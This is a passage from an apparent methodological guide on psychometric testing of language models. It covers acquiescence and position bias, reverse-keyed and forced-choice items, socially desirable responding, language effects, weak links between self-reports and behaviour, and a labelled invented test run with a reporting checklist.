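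The result also doesn't show that the bias is toward the word "agree" rather than toward a position in the list. A model that always picks the last option gives the same answer to every item within either order, so a scale without reverse-keyed items looks consistent both times. Distinguishing the two biases requires comparing the same model's b in the two orders, and the article's main text doesn't report that comparison.

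That text calls the reversed condition "flipped anchors" but doesn't specify whether the numbers moved with the labels, which determines how a preference for the number 5 would affect the answers. So although the bias Meyer and colleagues measured is clearly directional, averaging over option orders might remove some of it.

### Crossing keying with option order

A tester can measure the two parts by giving every item in both orders. Write a for the pull towards agreement wherever it appears, and q for the pull towards the end of the list. With agreement listed last, the two add up, so b = a + q. With agreement listed first, they oppose each other, so b = a − q. Therefore

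a = (b with agreement last + b with agreement first) ÷ 2

q = (b with agreement last − b with agreement first) ÷ 2

Here is an example for a model with a trait level of 3.6:

| | Agreement listed last | Agreement listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer to forward-keyed items | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Mean answer to reverse-keyed items | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Estimated trait level | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Estimated bias | 0.5 | 0.1 |

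The pull towards the label is 0.3, and the pull towards the last position is 0.2. Averaging over the two orders removes the position pull but leaves the label pull, which would shift a BFI-44 Openness score by 0.18.

Because there are four means and only three unknowns, the tester can also check whether the estimated trait level is the same in both orders, as it should be. If the estimate moves to the other side of the midpoint when the tester reverses the scale, the model probably did not adjust its answers to the new meanings of the numbers.

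The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Both pulls add the same amount to every answer. This fails near the ends of the scale, where a model that already answers 5 can't go any higher, and it ignores the shrinkage towards the midpoint described earlier.
- Position is the only thing that changes sides. If the letters or numbers stay in place while the labels move, q includes any preference for the last letter or number. If they move with the labels, a preference for the number 5 becomes part of a.
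- The two kinds of item are equally easy to agree with. "Is sometimes shy, inhibited" is a reverse-keyed Extraversion item, and a talkative person could honestly agree with it. Several items like this would give even an unbiased respondent a positive b.

Human answers to the same items can help with the last problem. If people also average a b of 0.2 on the scale, item wording may account for that much of the model's b.

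A single BFI trait gives only a rough estimate of b. If answers vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 1 beyond what the equation predicts, the standard error of b is 0.34 to 0.40 for each trait. Averaging b over the five traits lowers the standard error to about 0.16. The estimate of q is more precise because the same items appear in both orders, so differences between items cancel.

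### Reversing the scale on half the items

For questionnaires with no reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, which would take fewer resources. They call this "a distinct and untested manipulation", and no later personality study appears to have tried it.

The method would remove only one part of the bias, by the reasoning above. A pull towards the last position changes direction on the items with a reversed scale, so it cancels in the total. A pull towards agreement still raises the score on every item, because all the items are forward-keyed. In the example, the method would remove the 0.2 and leave all of the 0.3. It therefore can't replace reverse-keyed items unless the tester already knows that the model has no preference for agreement.

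The closest published experiment concerns moral judgements. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with various reasoning settings. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others asked whether it opposed the action, which serves the same purpose as forward and reverse keying. Each question appeared both with "yes" first and with "no" first.

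Huang split the bias in the same way, attributing half the sum of the biases in the two orders to the word and half their difference to its position. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no" when "yes" came first. Of this, 0.70 came from the word and 0.21 from its position, so averaging over the two orders would have removed less than a quarter of the bias.

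The two parts can also change independently. With maximum reasoning, the position pull in Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.13 to 0.02, but its preference for a particular word persisted, so a tester who measured only the effect of option order would have thought the bias was nearly gone.

A further test replaced the labels "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no bias in the yes/no version, with a word pull of 0.03. With neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. Perhaps a bias against writing "yes" had cancelled a tendency to affirm in the yes/no version. Only the combined effect matters for a trait score, and reverse-keyed items capture it. But this effect can change with the labels, so the tester should estimate b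 using the same labels as in the final test.

Huang's results also count against treating b as a constant. The bias was largest when a model was close to indifferent between the two sides of a dilemma, and it nearly disappeared when the model clearly favoured one. If personality items work the same way, a model with firm answers about its honesty and weak ones about its talkativeness will have a different b for each trait.

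### Might models misread reverse-keyed items?

All of these estimates assume that models understand the reverse-keyed items. If a model read every such item as forward-keyed, its F and R would both equal θ, and the formulas would give an estimated trait level of 3 and a bias of θ − 3. A very sociable model would appear to have a neutral trait level and a strong bias towards agreeing, while a very unsociable one would appear neutral with a strong bias towards disagreeing. Across a group of such models, F and R would correlate perfectly, and the bias would run in both directions, much as Meyer and colleagues observed.

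People make similar mistakes. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024), from IEA, which runs the TIMSS school assessments, discusses a scale on which fourth-grade pupils rate their own ability in mathematics. Pupils who rate their ability low should disagree with the positive statements and agree with the negative ones, but not all pupils answer consistently. Test designers still mix the two kinds of statement, as the OECD does in all the scales of its Survey on Social and Emotional Skills to adjust for response bias.

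Models could have particular trouble with negation, such as the "not" in "Am not easily bothered by things". To test this, Meyer and colleagues recalculated the correlations using only reverse-keyed items without a negation. The correlations changed by −.03 to +.08, so negation can't explain the result.

Misreading and yea-saying also predict different patterns across traits. A model that describes itself as agreeable and calm but misreads the reverse-keyed items will have a positive b on Agreeableness and a negative b on Neuroticism, whereas a yea-sayer will have a positive b on both. Meyer and colleagues report that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, especially within a single questionnaire, which fits a response bias better than misreading. A tester unsure about a particular model can also ask it, in a fresh context, whether agreeing with the statement indicates more or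 less of the trait.

### Differences that aren't a general lean

Even if most of the variation on personality scales is bias, models may differ in other ways. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for such differences in word ratings. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how pleasant, exciting or moral each word was. With five repetitions, this produced 74.9 million ratings.

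For each scale, the researchers divided the variance in ratings into four parts: differences between words on which the models agreed, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's response to particular words, and noise. The differences on which models agreed accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average. Models' responses to particular words averaged 16.9%, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seemed.

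These specific responses formed a pattern that random noise wouldn't produce. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's deviations on one scale from deviations on the other 13 scales. A model's own deviations explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as other models' deviations did, on average.

The method doesn't separate every kind of response bias from individuality. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than other models do gives unusually high ratings to some words and unusually low ones to others, and the analysis counts this as a response to particular words. The scales also have no reverse-keyed versions, so the method can't distinguish a model that really finds most words exciting from one that tends to choose high numbers.

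A tester can apply the same analysis to a questionnaire if several models answer the same items. The tester could then recognise a real difference in Extraversion, because a more extraverted model would give higher answers to "Is talkative" and lower answers to "Tends to be quiet" than the others, in either option order.

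## What else the score depends on, and whether it predicts behaviour

Even if a tester presents each item in a fresh context, balances the option orders and gives forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equal weight, the score will still depend on each statement's wording, its language and how flattering it is. Without these influences, the score still might not match how the model behaves when people use it.

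### Why a flattering answer looks like a trait

The keying analysis counts a preference for flattering answers as part of the trait. An agreeable respondent and one who only wants to look good would both accept "Respect others" and reject "Cut others to pieces".

The ratings in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* show how closely the two overlap. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement would be in an adult, from 1 to 9. The next table averages the published ratings for 60 statements by trait and key. The last two columns give θ and b for an imaginary respondent who has no traits and answers purely by desirability, from 1 for a statement rated 1 to 5 for a statement rated 9.

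| Trait | Desirability, forward-keyed | Desirability, reverse-keyed | Estimated trait level | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 7.88 | 3.83 | 4.01 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness | 8.39 | 1.79 | 4.65 | 0.04 |
| Extraversion | 7.69 | 3.22 | 4.12 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 8.25 | 2.08 | 4.54 | 0.08 |
| Neuroticism | 1.95 | 8.40 | 1.39 | 0.09 |

This respondent appears kind, organised and calm, with very little directional bias on most traits. Reversing the options wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the answers depend on the content of the statements.

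In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5's average scores over 20 runs of the BFI were more flattering than the human averages on four of the five traits. It scored 4.69 on Openness (humans averaged 3.98), 4.69 on Conscientiousness (3.55), 4.27 on Agreeableness (3.66) and 2.11 on Neuroticism (3.04). But it scored only 3.10 on Extraversion, slightly below the human 3.18, so a general preference for flattering answers can't explain the whole profile.

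The pattern also appears outside English. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) describes a study in which seven models and 70 people answered questionnaires in German. The models' answers scored higher on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than the people's did.

These comparisons can't show whether the models describe themselves too favourably. Companies train chatbots to be patient and helpful, so a high Agreeableness score might be accurate. In the Mainz study, human raters also scored the models' texts higher than the people's texts on every trait. But the texts were self-descriptions, so the same bias could have affected them.

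### Asking the model to look good

One way to measure the bias is to give the questionnaire twice, first asking for honest answers and then asking the respondent to make a really good impression. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* did this with nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented personas with known levels of the Big Five traits.

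For each trait, the researchers subtracted the honest score from the "good impression" score, and switched the sign for Neuroticism so a positive number always meant a more flattering score. They divided the mean shift across personas by the standard deviation of the shifts. On ordinary rating scales, every model shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits. Most models' average effect was above 0.5, the level at which the study recommends against using the format. Each prompt contained only one statement, so presenting items separately does not prevent this distortion.

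The effect size doesn't translate directly into points on the scale. If all the personas shift by about 0.3 points and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect size is 3, which sounds very large. If the standard deviation were 1, the same average shift would give an effect size of 0.3.

The experiment also measures how much a model can improve its image when asked to, not how flattering its ordinary answers are. If the answers of a model without a persona barely change, it may have answered honestly both times, or its ordinary answers may already have been as flattering as the scale allows.

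### Choosing between equally flattering statements

The same study tested a format that makes it harder to look good. The researchers arranged the 60 statements in 30 pairs, each with two statements about different traits that had nearly equal desirability ratings. "Respect others" was paired with "Remain calm under pressure" (both 9.00), and "Worry about things" (2.70) with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" (2.63). Ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 on average and by 0.18 at most. The model rated which statement described it better on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

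The matching relied on desirability ratings from the two AI models. To check these ratings, the researchers had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and each model's ratings correlated with the human ones at .95.

This forced-choice format reduced the shift in every model, typically to below 0.5, though some models still shifted noticeably. The trait estimates were generally less accurate, but for most models their correlation with the personas' assigned traits stayed at .50 or above. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the pairs, which provided 30 answers per questionnaire instead of 60.

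Scoring is harder than with a rating scale. If the tester gives a point to the trait of whichever statement wins, the total number of points is always the same, and no model can score high on everything. The researchers instead used a model in which each statement has a strength

u = a × θ

where θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and a is positive for a forward-keyed statement and negative for a reverse-keyed one. The answer depends on the difference between the strengths of the right-hand and left-hand statements, divided by √2.

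Under this formula, the format can miss real differences between respondents. In the published inventory, every pair contains either two flattering statements or two unflattering ones. Suppose all the statements measure their traits equally strongly, and a respondent becomes one unit more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open, and one unit less neurotic. Both statements in each pair then change in strength by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A respondent who really had all five desirable traits to the same degree would therefore answer just like one who was average on all of them.

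In practice, statements differ in how strongly they measure a trait, so the answers still contain some information about the overall level. But flattery falls partly because the design can hardly detect a general shift in the desirable direction, whether real or faked. The format is therefore better for comparing traits within a model, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, than for comparing the model's general goodness with people's.

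Estimating the scoring model requires answers from many respondents, so a tester with one model and no personas can't do it from scratch. The study had up to 900 completed questionnaires per format, from nine models, 50 personas and two instructions. Pairs can also bring back position bias. In the published list, the Agreeableness statement is on the left in all 12 of its pairs and the Openness statement is on the right in all 12 of its pairs, so the tester should present each pair in both orders.

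### Items that name the trait

Many questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. "Has a forgiving nature", for example, almost names Agreeableness. Song and colleagues gave seven models each item with a trait definition and asked whether the item measured that trait. For the BFI-44, the models' average F1 was 0.83. (F1 combines missed matches and false matches into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

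The researchers then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious while keeping the scoring direction. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They measured how much of the variation in a model's item scores came from differences between traits. Across eight models, this share fell from an average of 49% to 24% after the rewrite. Assigning the items to traits at random would give about 9%.

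This suggests that models gave consistent answers partly because they could tell which items belonged together. But the new wording also changed how demanding the items were. Someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation, so some of the lost consistency may come from comparing strong claims with mild ones.

Instruction tuning may make models more responsive to obvious wording. On the original version of a 40-item values questionnaire, the equivalent share was 42% in four base models and 61% in their instruction-tuned versions. With the rewritten items, it was 45% in both groups. Four pairs of models are too few to establish this firmly, and Song and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind on the BFI-44.

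### The same questionnaire in another language

A translation changes the wording of every item. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a study in *Royal Society Open Science* in which researchers gave the BFI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. All five answered in English and Chinese, and Le Chat also in French. The researchers repeated each test 30 times.

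ChatGPT-4o's average Openness score was 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese. The difference of 0.71 is about one standard deviation of human scores and far too large to be random variation between runs. In the cooperation study above, GPT-4o's Openness varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25. With that much variation and 30 runs in each language, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.06.

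Yea-saying is an unlikely explanation, because it would mostly cancel out on the BFI-2's balanced scales. The translated statements may be stronger or less flattering than the originals, or the model may describe itself differently in Chinese. A tester could separate some of these causes by combining English items with Chinese instructions, and Chinese items with English instructions.

Either way, ChatGPT-4o's Openness score depends on the language of the test. A company that wants to describe a chatbot for Chinese users should test it in Chinese and compare the result with Chinese norms. Contreras cites an earlier study in which scores differed by 5% to 20% between translated versions, so the effect isn't limited to one model or one questionnaire.

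### Self-descriptions and behaviour in 25 models

If a personality score describes a model, it should help predict what the model does. Contreras tested this using five scales derived from the 240 statements about chatbot behaviour described earlier, and 20 prompts written in the style of ordinary users, such as a request for restaurant recommendations. Each of the 25 models responded to each prompt five times, producing 2,500 samples of behaviour.

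Three AI judges rated the samples, though none rated models from its own company. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of them, giving 906 sets of ratings. Contreras then correlated the models' self-reports with the human ratings, scale by scale:

| Scale | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
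| Responsiveness | adapts and engages | .18 | .59 | .68 |
| Deference | withholds its own judgment | −.10 | .25 | .55 |
| Guardedness | cautious, refuses unclear requests | −.14 | .63 | .78 |
| Boldness | original, opinionated | .10 | .55 | .70 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers and offers | .40 | .53 | .56 |

The last column is the correlation that would appear if self-reports and behaviour matched perfectly apart from random error in each. It is the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

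The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. People and AI judges agreed with each other much better, at .51, so the models differed in ways observers could recognise. On Guardedness, Claude Opus 4.6's self-report was about two standard deviations less cautious than the average model's, but people rated it slightly more cautious than average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report was close to average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more cautious than average.

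Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is 71% of the highest correlation that could be expected, but with only 25 models the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported Verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (r = .12). At most, the self-reports predicted whether people thought the model added things nobody had asked for.

Using AI judges alone would have given a more favourable result for one scale, Responsiveness. Models' self-reported scores correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Models may associate responsiveness with similar kinds of replies, but Contreras considers the evidence only suggestive.

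Contreras also compared two kinds of self-report, the Likert items and the 60 scenarios, and found that the models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other (mean r = −.067). Each of the 12 tendencies had only five scenarios, so random error probably lowered the correlation. Still, a model with a high Likert score for caution may not choose the cautious response to a scenario.

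### Is the human questionnaire to blame?

Zierahn (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, argues that human personality frameworks give misleading descriptions of models, and calls for evaluations developed for models. Contreras's study directly tests whether better-suited items solve the problem. Its items describe things chatbots do, but the self-reports still barely matched behaviour. Choosing more relevant traits is therefore not enough, at least with this kind of self-report.

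The study doesn't rule out that some questionnaire could predict behaviour. The prompts came from an earlier set, only four targeted each scale, and Contreras never reversed the Likert scale. The correlations on individual scales are also uncertain. The confidence interval for Responsiveness, for example, extends to .46.

Song and colleagues did average over both scale directions, and they compared the BFI-44 with a different measure of behaviour. They used 104 real questions and requests for advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, researchers had asked 681 people how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and had linked replies to the traits of the people who identified with them. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply, then ranked the five traits for each model by the average log-probability of the replies linked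 to them.

The BFI-44 and its ten-item version ranked the five traits similarly, with an average correlation of .77. The correlation between the BFI-44 and the reply probabilities averaged only .26 over eight models, ranging from −.50 in two models to .90 in another. Correlations between random rankings of five traits have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the individual figures mean little, and even the average is compatible with no relationship.

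This measure may rank a trait low only because its replies are long, since a longer reply usually has a lower total probability. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length, but other features of the writing could have a similar effect. Models also rarely produce exactly these replies, so the probabilities are only a substitute for observing what they write.

Neither study tests whether BFI scores predict how models behave in free conversation, because Contreras observed what models wrote but used different scales, and Song and colleagues compared BFI scores with fixed replies. Despite their different weaknesses, both studies found little agreement between questionnaire scores and behaviour, so it is risky to assume that a good score describes how a model behaves.

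### The evidence that scores do track text

Serapio-García and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They measured and manipulated the apparent personalities of 18 models (St John's College, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*) and avoided giving a model the whole questionnaire at once (Gates Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*).

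The models answered a 300-item inventory and the shorter BFI with the same set of contextual prompts. If both questionnaires measure Extraversion, a prompt that raises the Extraversion score on one should also raise it on the other, and should affect the remaining traits less. Large instruction-tuned models passed this test, and Contreras puts the correlations for the largest of them at about .80 to .90. Base models were less consistent.

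The researchers also wrote prompts that set a trait to one of nine levels. These prompts changed how strongly the trait appeared in both the models' questionnaire scores and the social media posts they wrote. In some models, then, a trait score can reflect how strongly the trait appears in the text the model generates.

### Varying the persona or comparing the models

These results don't contradict Contreras's, because the two studies ask different questions. Serapio-García and colleagues changed the persona within a model, while Contreras compared models without assigned personas. Here is an invented example with two models' Extraversion scores and human ratings of their writing:

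| Persona | Model A: questionnaire | Model A: writing | Model B: questionnaire | Model B: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very introverted | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| None | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Very extraverted | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Within each model, higher questionnaire scores go with more extraverted writing, so a study of personas would find a strong correlation. Without a persona, however, model A scores higher but model B's writing is more extraverted, so a buyer who used the scores to choose the more sociable chatbot would choose the wrong one.

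A persona prompt affects both the model's questionnaire answers and its writing. A model told to be extremely talkative can agree with "Is talkative" and write chatty posts because it follows the same instruction in both tasks. This supports using the questionnaire to check whether a persona prompt has worked as intended. But it doesn't show that differences between models without personas have the same cause in both tasks.

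Personas also cover a wider range than models do, which makes a high correlation more likely. Suppose the questionnaire and the ratings measure the same thing, each with a random error of 0.4 points. If the true levels have a standard deviation of 1.2 across personas, the correlation is 1.44 ÷ (1.44 + 0.16) = .90. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.2 across models, the correlation is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.16) = .20, even though the measures are just as accurate. A low correlation across models can therefore mean that the models hardly differ. This is a poor explanation for Contreras's result on Guardedness, because the self-reports and the human ratings each distinguished the models fairly reliably but did not match.

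Success with one kind of persona may not extend to another. Song and colleagues asked seven models to answer as members of demographic groups, such as people aged 20 to 39 or people with right-wing views. They compared how each persona changed the models' values with the differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. Their measure is 1 when the two have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.60 for the 40-item values questionnaire but −0.03 for the probabilities of the fixed replies. For the group aged 20 to 39, the figures were 0.95 and −0.26.

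A prompt such as "you are very talkative" specifies the behaviour directly, but when a prompt gives an age, the model has to infer what a person of that age would value and how that would affect a reply. The two studies also measured behaviour differently, so it isn't clear how much of their disagreement comes from the personas. Testers who use personas should also check what the model writes under the same prompts, because a persona could convincingly change the questionnaire answers without changing the writing.

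## Checking a completed test and reporting it

Before comparing a model's scores with its behaviour, the tester should check whether the run worked. Software errors, refusals and response biases change the scores, and counting the raw answers reveals most of them.

### An invented run

All the results in this example are invented. A tester gives the BFI-44 to a chat model, with a fresh context for each item. The letters A to E stay in alphabetical order, while the labels from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly" move through all five rotations. Because the temperature is 1, the tester repeats each item six times in each rotation, for a total of 44 × 5 × 6 = 1,320 calls.

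In the table, the ordinary score is the usual trait score, and the balanced score gives forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equal weight. The last column shows how much the ordinary score changes when "Agree strongly" is listed first instead of "Disagree strongly".

| Trait | Forward-keyed mean | Reverse-keyed mean, before rescoring | Ordinary score | Balanced score | Change with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
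| Openness | 4.2 | 2.6 | 4.04 | 3.80 | +0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.5 | 2.1 | 4.23 | 4.20 | +0.06 |
| Extraversion | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.40 | 3.30 | +0.50 |
| Agreeableness | 4.6 | 1.8 | 4.42 | 4.40 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.05 | 2.00 | +0.09 |

Taken at face value, the test results describe a model that is open, organised, kind, calm and fairly sociable. Five checks help the tester decide how much of that description to believe.

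### Invalid answers

On the first attempt, 33 of the 1,320 calls (2.5%) produced no valid answer. The software retried those calls with the same prompt until each produced a valid answer, so the final data look complete.

Of the 33 failures here, 18 were on one item, "Is depressed, blue", where 60% of first attempts failed. The overall failure rate of 2.5% is not alarming. When Schelb and colleagues compared prompts on another questionnaire, their software could not match 1.99% of replies to an option when the prompt gave plain instructions, and 1.17% when it asked for JSON.

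The tester should read the failed replies. Failures spread evenly over the items suggest a formatting problem or a token limit that is too low, and the tester should fix the prompt and rerun the whole test. Failures in only one rotation suggest an error in the code that builds the list. Here the model replied that it has no moods, so the tester reports the refusals and calculates the score with and without the refused item. Leaving it out raises Neuroticism from 2.05 to 2.16, which doesn't change the conclusion.

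Missing answers can damage a test's results. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in English and Chinese. After up to five attempts per item, 13.32% of the items still had no valid answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.81% of its items unanswered, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite left only 1.94%. The rate also varied by scale, from under 3.4% on social dominance to 35.56% on one of the two extraversion scales. An item counted as answered if any attempt succeeded, so these figures don't show how often models failed on the first attempt.

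Shao and colleagues averaged whatever valid answers remained on a scale, even if there was only one. This method can upset the balance between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If a model refused two of the four reverse-keyed Agreeableness items on the BFI-44, the share of its directional response bias that remains in the score would rise from 11% to 43%.

### Items that always get the same answer

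Eleven of the 44 items received the same label on all 30 calls. Six always received "Agree strongly", including "Is a reliable worker", and five always received "Disagree strongly", including "Starts quarrels with others". Position bias can't explain this because the labels appeared in every position, and a general tendency to agree can't explain the five disagreements. The model was responding to the content of these items, though perhaps only to how flattering they are.

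If a model gives almost every item the same label regardless of the item's key, as five of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested did, it has not responded to the statements and its trait scores are meaningless. If it instead gives an item the same letter on all 30 calls, the letter or its position has determined the answer.

A third possibility is that the six repeats are identical for every item and order. In that case, either the temperature setting had no effect, or the software saved the first reply and returned it five more times. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that custom research software may store replies this way. The tester should turn off the storage and run the repeats again. In the invented run, answers to the other 33 items varied between repeats, so the temperature setting did work.

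### Positions and letters

The model chose A on 370 calls (28%) and each of the other letters on about 18%. If only content mattered, each letter's expected share would be 20%, and chance would rarely move a share by more than two percentage points. By the calculation described earlier, position or letter determined roughly one answer in ten.

The letters stayed in the same order throughout, so the tester would have to repeat some items with the letters reversed to learn whether the model prefers the letter A or the first position. This is optional if the aim is only to score the model, because the rotations balance both preferences. If the model chose one letter for 60% or more of its answers, the tester would have reason to change the format before interpreting any trait.

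### Differences between option orders

The overall figure is one in ten, but items differ widely. On "Is talkative", the model chose A on 23 of 30 calls, and its mean answer rose from 2.3 with "Disagree strongly" first to 5.0 with "Agree strongly" first. This item accounts for two thirds of the change in Extraversion. The variation between repeats suggests that noise in the last column of the table is about 0.1, so the changes for Conscientiousness, Agreeableness and Neuroticism are too small to interpret.

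If nearly every item changed this much, the tester should suspect the scoring key and compare a few raw replies with the lists the model was given. If only a few items change, the model probably has no firm answer to them. The tester should keep "Is talkative" despite the result and report the scores for each order. Dropping it would barely move the balanced Extraversion score, from 3.30 to 3.31, and would hide from readers how unstable the answers were.

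Small differences between answers can be misleading too. Schwager and colleagues found that some changes to the prompt hardly affected the answers of Llama-3.2-1B, and concluded that the model was not processing those parts of the prompt. A model whose answers don't depend on option order should still answer opposite statements differently.

### Forward-keyed against reverse-keyed items

Meyer and colleagues plot two profiles for each model, one from forward-keyed items and one from rescored reverse-keyed items. In the invented run, Openness is 4.2 on the forward-keyed profile and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed one. The directional response bias is half the difference, which is 0.4 for Openness and averages 0.3 over the five traits.

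This matters most for Openness because so few of its items are reverse-keyed. The ordinary score of 4.04 is slightly above the human average of 3.98 quoted earlier, while the balanced score of 3.80 is below it. A tester who used only the ordinary score could mistake the model's tendency to agree for unusual openness.

The result is worse if the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means are both high, or both low, before rescoring. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found an extreme case in their workplace survey. The two means were 2.00 apart for people but only 0.21 apart for a model called Microsoft-Decision-1, because it answered most negated statements as if they were positive. Yea-saying can produce the same pattern, so the next step is to ask the model, in a fresh context, what agreeing with each reverse-keyed item would mean.

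### High scores on every trait

Suppose the tester runs a second invented model and obtains the scores in the fourth column below.

| Trait | Forward-keyed mean | Reverse-keyed mean | Score without rescoring | Ordinary score | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.28 | 3.96 | 3.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.04 | 3.51 | 3.40 |
| Extraversion | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.09 | 3.41 | 3.15 |
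| Agreeableness | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.06 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| Neuroticism | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.99 | 3.01 | 2.75 |

The program that produced these scores never rescored the reverse-keyed items. The model agreed with "Worries a lot" and agreed even more with "Remains calm in tense situations", and the program counted both answers toward Neuroticism. Someone who missed this error could describe the model as warm, energetic and conscientious but very anxious, and explain the anxiety as a side effect of safety training.

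Rescoring lowers Neuroticism to 3.01, but Openness still looks high at 3.96. The balanced scores show that most of that elevation also came from yea-saying, since the model's bias is about 1 point on every trait.

The same error is harder to notice in a model that agrees less. Without rescoring, the first model would score 3.88, 3.43, 3.48, 3.36 and 2.95, which looks unremarkable and hides its very low Neuroticism. Running the scoring program on an imaginary respondent who answers 5 to every item is a reliable test. Correct code gives 4.20 for Openness and lower scores for the other traits, while code that skips the rescoring gives 5.00 for all five.

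### The verdict on the first model

The first model's answers consistently described a conscientious, agreeable and calm personality. Its Openness is moderately high, though the ordinary score is biased slightly upward. Its Extraversion score of 3.30 is not good evidence of moderate sociability, because its answers to those items depended so much on the order of the options.

All three clear results are flattering, and none of the five checks can distinguish an accurate self-description from a flattering one. Lin recommends limiting claims to what the model produced under the tested conditions, here one prompt, one model version and one week.

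The 1,320 answers also come from one model, not 1,320 respondents. A comparison of the two invented models applies only to those two and can't support a claim about, say, open-weight and proprietary models in general. With fewer than about five models, Lin advises treating such comparisons as descriptive.

### What others need to repeat the test

A report of the first run should contain at least the following.

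| What to report | In the invented run |
|---|---|
| Model | provider, exact version identifier, first and last date of the calls |
| Prompts | system prompt, all 44 items, and one complete prompt for each rotation |
| Context | new conversation for every item, memory off |
| Option orders | five rotations, letters fixed, every item in every order six times |
| Decoding settings | temperature 1, other sampling settings, token limit, reasoning off |
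| Calls | 1,320 planned, 1,357 sent including retries |
| Exclusions | 33 failed first attempts, 18 on one item; no items excluded |
| Scoring | list of reverse-keyed items, parsing rules, both kinds of trait score |
| Raw data | one row per call, with the list shown, the full reply, the label chosen and the score |

Test dates matter because companies update models without changing the models' public names. Lin cites a study that found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Shao and colleagues tested one prompt in April 2026 and another in June. Because they give the dates, readers can see that a model update might explain some of the difference in results.

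Their paper also shows why a report needs to state the context explicitly. It describes the items as presented "sequentially in the original order", which could easily mean that they shared one conversation. Only a later passage makes clear that every item was a separate request with no history.

Readers can use the number of queries to check the design. Shao and colleagues planned 14,130 queries, or 157 items for each of 90 administrations, but the item counts in the questionnaires' names add up to 155. The two extra items are probably the attention checks in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which don't count towards its scores.

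For open-weight models, the report should also give the numerical precision. Schelb and colleagues used versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit them into memory, and the compressed versions may not answer exactly like the originals. Their software keeps the models, prompt template, personas and questionnaire in one configuration file, which is convenient to publish.

### What the published checklists leave out

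The most widely supported advice is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist of 14 core items published in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026). According to its *Expert panel* page, 80 researchers developed it. It covers most of the table above, including the exact model version, access date, settings, number of runs, prompts, post-processing, and whether the calls were separate or part of a chat.

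GUIDE-LLM has no item for reporting the order of the answer options. Publishing the exact prompt reveals the order if it never changed, but publishing a template with a slot for a shuffled list does not. Reporting conversation transcripts and the number of calls is optional. A personality study could therefore complete every core item without giving readers enough information to check for position bias.

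The checklist is still useful for everything else. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed copy, which states that each request contained a single message with no history and that the model names may later point to different versions.

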